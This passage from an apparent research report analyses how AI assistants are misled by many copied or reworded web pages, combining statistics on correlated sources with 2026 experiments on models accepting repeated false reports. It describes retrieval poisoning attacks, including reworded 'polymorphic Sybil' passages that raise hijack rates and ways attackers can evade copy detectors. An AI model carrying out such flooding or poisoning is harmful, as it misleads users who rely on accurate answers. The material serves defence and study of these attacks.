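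3. The two averages are equally good when these variances are equal, that is, when n = (a + b) / (a + b/m).
4. Dividing the top and bottom by a + b, and using r = a/(a + b), gives

n = m / (1 + r(m − 1))

This n is the effective number of sources. For six sources, it is 6/5.5, or about 1.1, at r = 0.9 and 6/2.65, or about 2.3, at r = 0.33.

| Sources (m) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
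| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1 |

The bottom row is the upper bound, 1/r. Averaging more reviews of the laboratory's results cannot remove the laboratory's own error, so at r = 0.33 sixty reviews carry less evidence than three independent tests. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

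The ceiling applies only if each new source is as closely related as the old ones. Adding ten reviews to an existing six, all correlated at r = 0.9, would raise the effective number from 1.09 to 1.10, whereas adding one independent test to the six would raise it to 2.09.

The formula is much older than the AI problem. Survey statisticians use it because six interviews in one household provide less information about a city than six interviews in different households. It assumes that all the sources are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the errors average out to zero over many cases. Under these conditions, the formula is exact for the accuracy of an average. If the errors also follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average contains all the information in the reports about the truth, so the formula is exact for the evidence as a whole.

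The formula is only an approximation for yes-or-no claims, which are most of the claims people put to an assistant. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) instead works with the odds that a claim is true. An independent report that is 70% reliable multiplies the odds by 7/3 if it supports the claim and divides them by 7/3 if it denies the claim. Wu applies the same discount to reports with a shared origin, so six supporting reports worth 1.1 independent ones multiply the odds by (7/3)^1.1, or about 2.5. Wu presents this as a heuristic that is exact only when r is 0 or 1.

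For the homeowner's question, we assume even prior odds and that every page is 70% reliable. If M's six reviews were independent, they would outnumber the four honest pages by two, and the system would assign an 84% probability to the claim that the filter removes lead. That probability falls to 50% at r = 0.1, 19% at r = 0.33 and 8% at r = 0.9. So even assuming a modest correlation among the six reviews removes M's advantage, provided the four honest pages are independent.

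The calculation still gives M's reviews too much weight. It assumes that they are honest attempts that sometimes fail, whereas M chose the answer before writing them. Setting r to 1 makes the six false reviews count as one, but that one still counts as a 70% reliable report. With no other sources, the system would assign 70% confidence to the false answer.

### Juries that share their evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a proof that supports the intuition that more agreeing voices mean more certainty. He showed that if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their judgments are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows and approaches certainty. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three and 92% of the time in a jury of eleven.

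Jurors are not necessarily independent just because they don't talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters in a secret ballot don't influence each other's votes, but their errors are still correlated if they heard the same lying witness. Web pages can share errors in the same way, so six reviewers who have never met will all be wrong if they relied on the same faulty test.

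*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's jury theorem to jurors who share the same evidence. In its model, the truth affects votes only through that evidence. In one example, someone who knows that a defendant is guilty learns that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". They should conclude that the evidence is badly misleading, and so the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too. Under Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent given the truth, the ten votes would carry no information about the eleventh.

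They prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors helps correct individual misreadings of the evidence, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. This also limits how confident an outsider can be in the verdict. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time. Then even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors justifies at most 90% confidence in guilt, so a court that requires 95% can never convict. The ceiling of 1/r also arises because averaging cannot remove a shared error.

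Additional sources can keep adding evidence only if each brings something new. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors who each run their own test on a patient add information, but doctors who all read the same test result add only interpretations of it. Even separate tests can all give wrong results if something in the patient's body interferes with them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026), at Apple, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Over 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had been equally accurate individually but independent,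 as in Condorcet's ideal, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

All the models gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models had been independent, it would have been right 99.99% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect from Dietrich and List's result, although some of these questions are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too. Kohli also checked whether it mattered that the method assumes equal correlations between models. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that doesn't need the assumption gave almost the same effective number (2.16 against 2.18).

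*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shops. The average correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between combinations from the same model family and 0.34 between different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. The panel still did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's roughly matched its best one, so a low effective number doesn't mean a panel is useless. Both studies measured models that judge text, so correlations between web pages could be much higher or lower.

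### One document, thirty-two reports

Bara tested the theory by having a small language model read short memos about invented companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue in full, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier figure, so the model had to calculate the total. The memo's total differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, to simulate an error at the origin. For each of 300 companies, the model read one memo up to 32 times. A formula then combined the estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

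When the formula treated every estimate as independent, adding estimates made its intervals less reliable. The interval contained the true revenue for 94.0% of the companies with one estimate, but for only 26.3% with 32 estimates from the same memo. Each extra estimate narrowed the interval as if it were new evidence, but the estimates hardly got closer to the truth. Intervals from a second formula, which allowed for the shared memo, contained the true revenue for between 85% and 94% of the companies.

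To check that the number of reports was not itself the problem, Bara kept it at 16 and varied how many separate memos the reports came from. With one memo, the formula that assumed independence covered the truth for 40.0% of the companies, while the formula that allowed for shared origins covered it for 86.0%. The difference shrank as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos, one per report, both formulas covered the truth for 92.7%.

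The better formula's coverage still fell short of 95% because it treated the model's reading errors as independent. A model that misread a memo once tended to misread it the same way again, and the correlation between these errors was 0.719. Combining them with the memo's own error raises r from 0.33 to about 0.81, which lowers the ceiling from 3.0 independent reports to about 1.2. A developer who asks 32 copies of one model to read the same page therefore gets little more evidence than one reading would give. When Bara added this correlation to the formula, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara made this revision only after the simpler formula failed, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of 100 companies, so the good fit is not just a result of adjusting the formula to the data.

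All of this comes from one small model and one artificial task. The exact percentages would change elsewhere, but the formula that assumes independence would become overconfident wherever many reports share an error. (A language model that reads ten retrieved pages applies neither formula unless a developer builds one in, and how it weighs repetition is a separate question.)

### Counting copies and discarding related reports

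A defender can make two opposite mistakes. One is to count copies as confirmations, which source flooding exploits. In the example with two 70% reliable reports, a system that treats a copy as an independent report will be 84.5% confident but right 70% of the time, so it will make about twice as many mistakes as its confidence implies.

The opposite mistake is to treat all related reports as one. Suppose two reporters attend the same press conference at the water utility. Both will be wrong if the utility is wrong, but if one mishears a figure, the other probably won't, so a reader gains something from having both articles. Bara shows that such reports together can never contain more information than their common origin, though a single report may contain much less. The loss from keeping only one depends on r. Six reports at r = 0.9 carry as much evidence as 1.1 independent reports, so dropping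 five loses little. At r = 0.33 they carry as much as 2.3, and dropping five loses more than half the evidence. Treating independent reports as one would leave a system 70% confident when it could be 84.5% confident, so a system that answers only above 80% would decline a question it could have answered.

Grouping pages by text similarity can merge independent sources and also separate sources that share an origin. Bara tested a common version of this method, which turns each report's explanation into an embedding and clusters similar embeddings. Each test used four reports, which came from either one memo or four, and whose explanations used either similar or different wording. Changing the wording changed the average number of clusters by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the wording was similar, the method merged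 62% of the pairs of reports that came from different memos. When the wording differed, it separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo. At every similarity threshold, at least one of these two error rates was 85% or higher.

The clustering method had almost no chance of detecting the origin in that experiment, because Bara had replaced the model's own explanations with text from fixed templates, which contained nothing about the memo. Ordinary pages contain more clues, such as copied quotations and the same wrong date. But the experiment does show that anyone who controls the wording can steer such a method, and a flooding attacker controls the wording of every page it plants. A filter that relies on wording may also count two separate measurements from honest pages as one, for example if the testing laboratory and the city utility both describe their lead tests in the standard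 phrases of the trade.

Avoiding both errors requires a reasonable value for r, which usually comes from comparing the sources' past mistakes. Kohli could do this because all nine models had answered the same 1,000 questions with known answers. Six review sites that appeared last month have no such record, and if they did, M could have made them disagree on unimportant questions to lower the measured correlation. Records of where each report came from help, but they don't prove independence, because two reports can share a source that nobody recorded, and an attacker can invent several origins as easily as several websites. A defender should set r close to 1 for pages with one operator, whatever their texts look like. If pages merely appear unconnected, a defender should use r = 0, the most optimistic value possible, only with some positive reason to believe that they are separate.

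## How language models count repeated and related sources

Experiments from 2026 show that many language models treat copies of a source as extra evidence. An instruction to ignore repetition helps some models but makes others less accurate. The strongest models can weigh related reports almost perfectly if the prompt states how closely the reports are related, but web pages don't come with that information. A developer who gives a model all ten pages instead of estimating their correlations therefore can't always rely on it to discount the repeats.

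### Copies of one false report

Metales and colleagues tested four models as fact-checkers: Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on a developer's own machine, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the answers. Each prompt listed one or more one-sentence reports under the names of invented outlets and asked whether the claim was true or false. Without any reports, no model accepted more than 1% of the false claims. The table gives the percentage each model accepted with reports.

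| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
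| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

Three copies of a report changed most of the small models' verdicts. Llama 3.2 switched from false to true on 52 of the 80 lies and never from true to false. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted single reports, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which could be chance, but it accepted every lie when the three reports were worded differently. It apparently treated differently worded reports as independent.

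Outlet names also affected the results. When all three copies carried the name of one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies, while phi4 still accepted about three times as many as after a single report. Famous names did not increase acceptance, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer lies (55% and 50%) when the identical copies appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, perhaps because three rival organisations would not normally print the same text.

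Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies after ten copies of each than after three. Some of phi4's answers exceeded the length limit and were counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate at ten copies from 50% to 61%. The longer prompt doesn't explain the drop either, because phi4 accepted 93% of the lies when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

Allowing the model to answer "unsure" helps against a single false report but much less against several. Phi4 accepted 33% of the lies after one report and answered "unsure" to the rest, but it accepted 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies, and 100% when the copies were worded differently.

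Prior knowledge gives better protection. When a lie contradicted a real fact, three differently worded reports persuaded phi4 only 25% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31%. (The homeowner's question is closer to the invented people, since a model is unlikely to know much about one particular water filter.)

### Repeated text, extra names and separate origins

The reports in that test never contradicted each other, but the homeowner's assistant would read six pages on one side and four on the other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle conflicting evidence. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, place or product, with one fact changed and a different source named in each. They then measured how the sources changed the probability of each answer.

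Most of the models favoured a government agency over a social media account. When the account's table appeared twice, every model switched to the account's version. Preferences shifted by an average of 30 percentage points when the same account supplied both copies, and by 34 when two accounts did. But when both account names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept favouring the government. So the models responded mainly to the second copy of the text, and very little to the second name.

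This is hard to reconcile with Llama 3.2 accepting no lies when one outlet supplied all three copies, because the same small Llama was among the 13 models. One test measured a shift between two rival answers and the other a verdict on a single claim, which may account for the difference. A defender can't assume that a model that ignored repetition in one prompt format will ignore it in another.

Some models do much better when the prompt states who observed what. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios, in some of which messengers pass on records made by original observers. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points. Adding a second messenger with the same record changed them by 6 points, and giving that messenger a separate record changed them by a further 59. A separate record also changed GPT-5.4's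 choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found models giving too little weight to a second source. They describe how a message that proposes an answer changes the model's odds on that answer, compared with some alternative:

odds after = (odds before)^w × s

The term s is the effect of the message itself, and w is the weight the model gives its prior belief. Bayes' rule requires w = 1, which means the model keeps everything it believed before. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. Now suppose a second message supports the same answer.

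1. After the first message, the odds are (odds before)^w × s₁.
2. The second message raises all of that to the power w and multiplies it by s₂.
3. The result is (odds before)^(w²) × s₁^w × s₂.

The first message's effect shrinks from s₁ to s₁^w when the second arrives, so two agreeing messages have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Measurements found this shortfall in all nine models, though in seven it was smaller than the formula predicts. The formula also suggests how a flood could weaken a model's prior knowledge. If w is 0.5, the model's original belief keeps only a quarter of its weight after two messages.

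Repeating a message exactly had much less effect than adding a different message that agreed with it. These models largely discounted copies, while those tested by Metales and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues often counted them. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. In the arithmetic test, a repeat was visibly the same tool reporting the same number, and the model could try the sum itself.

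Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *GraphEcho* that models of similar design can react in opposite directions to a repeated source. They gave models a claim supported by one fictional study, then presented the same study in five ways (as a table entry and a conclusion, for example), and finally used five separate studies with the same wording. Qwen3-4B's stated probability for the claim rose from 87.5% to 95.0% when one study appeared five times, and five separate studies added only another 0.4 points. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini at least distinguished repetition from additional studies, becoming less confident when one study appeared five times and more confident with five studies.

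The number of sources a model reports reading doesn't reveal how it weighs them. Qwen3-8B reported five separate sources when there was one, even though its confidence had fallen. Redundancy also led all four models tested to revisit the same study more often when they explored the evidence as agents with a limited number of steps. The share of steps spent on these visits rose by 6 to 39 percentage points.

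### Telling the model that reports share a source

Metales and colleagues also tested a note saying that the reports were reprints or rewrites of one story (last two rows of the table of lies). The note did not significantly change how many lies Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted fewer, especially with ten copies, where its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all of the lies when the copies carried the note.

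Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people when the note was present. It rejected three labelled copies much more often than a single unlabelled report, which it accepted 64% of the time. A model that counted the copies as one report would have treated the two cases alike, so Gemini seems to have taken the note as a warning that the claim was false. Where one agency supplies the only honest reporting on an event, such a note could lead a model to reject true news.

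The researchers also replaced the note with a table listing each report's outlet and the wire story behind it, with no instruction. Acceptance of the lies fell to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, while phi4 stayed at 88%. The table worked better than the explicit note for Flash and Llama 3.2. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model, though the models already accepted most of the lies.

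General warnings about repetition are even less effective. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of each source and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction reduced the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the preferences the models had shown without repetition.

A more specific rule for weighing evidence can have a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts on three Qwen models in scenarios where two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. Swapping these track records should change which source the model favours, but it changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1 percentage point. Restating the facts at the end of the prompt raised this effect to 26 points, and arranging them in a ledger did no better. Adding a rule for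 weighing the evidence raised it to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not respond to track records under any prompt, but the rule raised the effect of sources having separate origins from 36 to 58 points.

### The cost of counting each source once

Telling a model to count each source once discards evidence when related reports each contain information the others lack. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured this loss in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using artificial cases with an exact right answer.

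Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. Every report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, and the higher it is, the more often those reports are right or wrong together. The prompt includes all of this, so a perfect reasoner could calculate the exact probability that the answer is yes. The calculation below gives the value of three agreeing reports from one source at a correlation of 0.3.

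1. The source itself is right 74.9% of the time, and each report misstates the source's view 19.9% of the time. Together these make a report right 65% of the time.
2. If the claim is true, all three reports support it with probability 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or about 0.387.
3. If the claim is false, all three still support it with probability 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³, or about 0.135.
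4. The three reports therefore multiply the odds by 0.387/0.135, or about 2.87. One report alone multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power 1.70 is 2.87, the three reports are worth 1.70 independent ones.

The formula for the effective number of sources gives 1.88 here, so it slightly overstates the evidence for a yes-or-no claim.

The researchers then told several models to use only the earliest report from each source. An answer's error is the squared difference between the model's stated probability and the exact one. The table shows how much the instruction reduced the average error. Negative numbers mean the error increased.

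| Correlation between reports from one source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | 3.0 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, but when given it they followed it faithfully and became less accurate. An average error of 0.044 corresponds to missing the right probability by about 21 percentage points. If all six reports support a claim that started at even odds, and the reports are independent, the right probability is 97.6%, but counting one report per source gives 77.5%.

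Haiku 5.5 overcounts related reports. At a correlation of 1, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones when the right value is 1, so the instruction corrected a real fault. At low correlations, the instruction hurt Haiku more by making it discard evidence than it helped. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault and stayed too close to the starting odds. The instruction helped it when the reports were independent, even though it seldom gave the answer that the rule implied. Checking whether a model follows the instruction therefore doesn't show whether the instruction helps.

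Shao and colleagues report that a related study, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), found that statements about sources can also slightly weaken a model's response to documents that really are distinct. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which would lower the odds by 4 to 11%.

For the homeowner's question, counting each source once would be right for M's six reviews but wrong for the testing laboratory if it had published three separate tests of the filter. The instruction also makes each source's first report the one that counts, which is a poor choice if an attacker can influence the order of the reports.

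A gentler instruction avoided nearly all of the harm. It told the model that copies add nothing and that different reports from one source may add something, and asked it not to overcount or undercount. The instruction never raised the average error of the four models in the table by more than 0.0002, but it often helped little. At a correlation of 1, it reduced Haiku 5.5's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stricter rule.

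### How much a stronger model helps

When the prompt gives the correlations, stronger models clearly weigh related reports more accurately. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively, so they treated repeated reports as stronger evidence than the same number of independent reports.

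The strong models' results depend on having numbers for how dependent the reports are. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues withheld those numbers and described the dependence only as one of four verbal levels. The share of answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 100% to 32% for Opus 5.5 and 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because no reasoner could recover the exact figures from a verbal description. Both models still gave less weight to more closely related reports. A retrieval system usually has even less information, because it isn't told which pages share a source.

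Model strength explains much less of the variation in other tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted single reports far more readily than the much smaller phi4. In tests by Kawada and Kellis, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, adopted an answer shown to them in 45% and 33% of word-problem trials, respectively. Three of the Qwen models tested by Zhang and colleagues identified which of two sources had the better track record at least 99% of the time, but swapping the records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. The same swap reversed every choice GPT-6 Sol made. GPT-6 Sol also responded strongly to separate origins in one set of scenarios, but by only 0.7 points in another set that also varied track records and the quality of the evidence.

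A model may also fail to use a judgment it can make correctly. Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models rule-breaking solutions to logic puzzles. When asked to check the solutions and given space to work through them, 11 of the models rejected at least 90%. When the same solutions were offered as suggestions while the models were solving the puzzles, all 12 adopted between 93% and 100% of them. A model that can recognise six pages as copies when asked directly may therefore still be swayed by them when it writes an answer.

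### What a prompt can and cannot do

Some models will make good use of reliable information about which pages share an operator if the prompt includes it. That information has to be available already, because a prompt cannot generate it and Bara's proof showed that the reports alone may not contain it.

The information also has to come from somewhere an attacker can't write. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine arithmetic models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the user said a calculator had shown it than when the user merely believed it, even though nothing proved that there had been a calculator. Anyone who can write the text can claim a better origin for it, so the claim needs confirmation from outside the text. An attacker could also use a note against honest pages. M could write on its reviews that the four negative reports all copy one discredited test, and a model that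 treats such notes as warnings might reject all four. Nobody tested this attack in these experiments, but a developer can guard against it by keeping the system's own labels separate from the retrieved text and telling the model to ignore any such notes inside the pages.

The same instruction can help one model and harm another, so a developer has to measure its effect on the model in use. Shao and colleagues suggest running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and recording the probability the model gives each time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. If the score falls with the instruction by more than chance would explain, the instruction helps. The questions should include related honest reports as well as floods, since a test of only copies will favour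 the strictest rule.

The test needs repeating whenever the model or the prompt changes. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction not to show reasoning, Haiku 5.5's answers shrank from about 189 tokens (word fragments) to 15, and the number within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The second run took place later, so the instruction may not be the only cause. Even so, a product that asks for short answers should be tested that way.

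Training can reduce the effect of repetition more than a prompt can. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preferences between sources, including for source types it had not seen in training. But the repeated tables were exact copies, so the result may not hold for reworded pages.

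Training against repetition can also have side effects. Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for finding distinct sources and penalised it for revisiting old ones. Its accuracy rose by 41.5 percentage points on fictional claims but fell on real scientific claims. It also learned to stop searching early. When six sources were available, it reached about a third of them, down from more than four fifths before training. For models such as phi4 that ignore notes about shared sources, removing the copies before the model reads them is the more dependable approach.

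## Finding out which sources share an operator or an origin

To remove related pages before the model reads them, a system must first identify them. Bara proved that the reports alone are not enough to determine where they came from, but a builder can still find many clues in the text and in the sources' past mistakes, ownership records and web servers. Text comparisons take the least effort and mostly reveal a shared origin. Evidence of a shared operator usually comes from outside the text and takes longer to gather, so a system has to collect it in advance and look it up when a question arrives.

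### Shared wording

Metales and colleagues found near-copies by splitting the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two articles is the number of runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. The detector linked articles from different outlets at a similarity of about 0.6 or more. Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles takes 20 billion comparisons, so the researchers used MinHash, which reduces each article to a short list of numbers from which a computer can quickly estimate similarity. Ten retrieved pages form only 45 pairs, which a builder can compare directly.

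The detector linked 92% of 200 articles to their originals after the articles were edited the way newspapers edit agency copy, with the credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text removed. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each paraphrased the same 200 articles, the detector linked none of the 600 paraphrases to the originals.

Deleting boilerplate, defined as every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, removed most of the detector's false matches. This raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven of the 123 real links in the sample. Grouping can add errors too, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even if A and C have little in common. This was fairly rare in the news data, where 5% of the groups of three or more articles contained a pair below the threshold.

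### Shared names and figures

A rewritten article usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, whereas a reporter who covered the event separately tends to bring new ones. Metales and colleagues turned this into an entity-novelty test:

novelty = names, figures and quotations found only in the later report ÷ all those in the later report

If the later report contains ten such items and eight of them are in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The test treats any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event.

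The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. It caught only 11 (17%) of 63 pairs in which reporters at two outlets had worked from the same source, such as an agency story or a press release. Reporters who rework a press release usually add names and figures of their own. The five-word comparison was better at telling these pairs from independent ones, because some reporters keep long passages unchanged, so it makes sense to run both.

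An attacker can imitate the reporters by adding details to each rewrite. When the researchers told phi4 to invent three or four per rewrite, the test caught 74% of the rewrites instead of 91%. One miss may be enough, because a rewrite that escapes detection looks like a second source. If each of ten rewrites independently had a 9% chance of escaping, at least one would escape 61% of the time. The actual misses were concentrated in a few articles, so among 20 networks of ten rewrites each, at least one rewrite escaped in 15% of the networks. That rose to 50% when the rewrites contained invented details.

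The researchers also tested the two detectors together. They inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles, and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. The share of rewritten lies that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 10 points for Llama 3.2, which relies more on repetition. The detectors made no real difference when two sources had agreed on a lie without copying each other, and phi4 accepted 61% of those lies with the detectors and 62% without them.

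This test works poorly on short pages. It automatically flags any report that contains no names or figures, and it can't distinguish "the filter removes lead" from "the filter does not remove lead" because both contain the same entities. If the plumber's post mentions only the filter's name, the test will group it with M's reviews, even though it contradicts them.

### Similar meaning and the polymorphic Sybil study

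Embeddings could catch rewrites that share few words, but honest pages about the same subject also have similar meanings. Lee and Kim measured this trade-off by testing an embedding filter after their word-overlap filter caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. They call the reworded attack polymorphic Sybil poisoning.

For each question, a small Llama model wrote six passages of about 100 words and tried again if the passages overlapped too much. A larger model then checked that the group supported the false answer. The study compared these groups, whose word overlap averaged about 0.3, with groups of six near-identical passages. The table shows how the embedding filter performed at three thresholds.

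| Similarity needed to flag | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last column understates the problem for a builder because it counts single pairs. The four honest pages about the water filter form six pairs. If the pairs were independent, a threshold of 0.90 would link at least two of the pages about 54% of the time, and a threshold of 0.95 about 10% of the time. The 0.95 threshold looks usable against the attackers in this study, who kept only the word overlap low, but an attacker who also checked the embeddings could probably spread the passages further apart.

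Metales and colleagues found the same weakness in news. Embedding models rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original article as rewrites of that article. Independent reports typically scored 0.84 to 0.94, and rewrites 0.89 to 0.98. When each method was set to wrongly flag 5% of the comparison articles, the embeddings caught 46 to 75% of the rewrites and the entity-novelty test caught 91%.

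Lee and Kim also measured what the rewording does to the answers, sorting them into four outcomes:

- Gold means that the model gives the right answer.
- Hijack means that it gives the attacker's answer, so the hijack rate is the attack success rate.
- Abstention means that it declines to answer.
- Drift means that it gives some other wrong answer.

They gave Qwen2.5-72B 500 questions, each with six planted passages, two that supported the right answer and two others.

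| Planted passages | Gold | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six near-identical | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Six reworded | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Rewording the planted passages raised the hijack rate from 4.0% to 22.8%. Near-identical passages reduced correct answers just as much, but the model mostly refused or gave an answer nobody had planted. So a filter that removes only near-identical pages stops the version of the attack that was least likely to produce the attacker's answer.

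An evaluator who records only the hijack rate will miss most of the harm. In the full benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the same hijack rates, 21.2% and 21.0%, but Qwen abstained on 36.0% of the questions and drifted on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5% and drifted on 41.0%. Part of GPT-OSS's drift came from answers that ran past the length limit. Abstentions matter because a company that sells a rival product may benefit when an assistant declines to answer.

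The comparison of reworded and near-identical passages used one model, one fixed mix of passages and an extreme form of copying, so the gap could be larger or smaller in other settings. In an audit of 100 planted groups, only 76 supported the false answer under the strictest standard. Qwen's hijack rate on those 76 was 7.7 points higher than on the whole benchmark, so a more careful attacker might succeed more often than the attacks tested here.

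### Shared mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for detecting when one source has copied from another. It treats shared errors as stronger evidence of copying than shared correct facts, just as a teacher would suspect two students who gave the same unusual wrong answers in an exam. The method compares the facts that sources publish about the same list of items, so it can link two sites whose prose has nothing in common.

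The method needs four settings. This example assumes that one in five pairs of sources includes a copier, a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other source, a source working alone is wrong 20% of the time, and each item has five equally likely wrong values. The method uses these settings to calculate how each kind of match changes the odds that one source copied the other.

1. Two independent sources both give the right value with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768. Each shared right value therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 0.768/0.64, or 1.2.
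2. Two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.008. With copying, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.008 = 0.1616. Each shared wrong value multiplies the odds by about 20.
3. A copier can differ from the other source only on the 20% of items it handles alone, so each disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.2.

Suppose two of M's sites also list the capacity of ten other water filters, and the manufacturers' data sheets give the right figures. The two sites agree on eight filters, giving the right figure for six and the same wrong figure for two. The starting odds of copying are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the final odds are 0.25 × 1.2⁶ × 20.2² × 0.2², or about 12, which is a 92% probability. The testing laboratory and the consumer magazine also agree on eight of the ten, but all eight of their shared figures are right. Their final odds are 0.25 × 1.2⁸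 × 0.2², which is a 4% probability.

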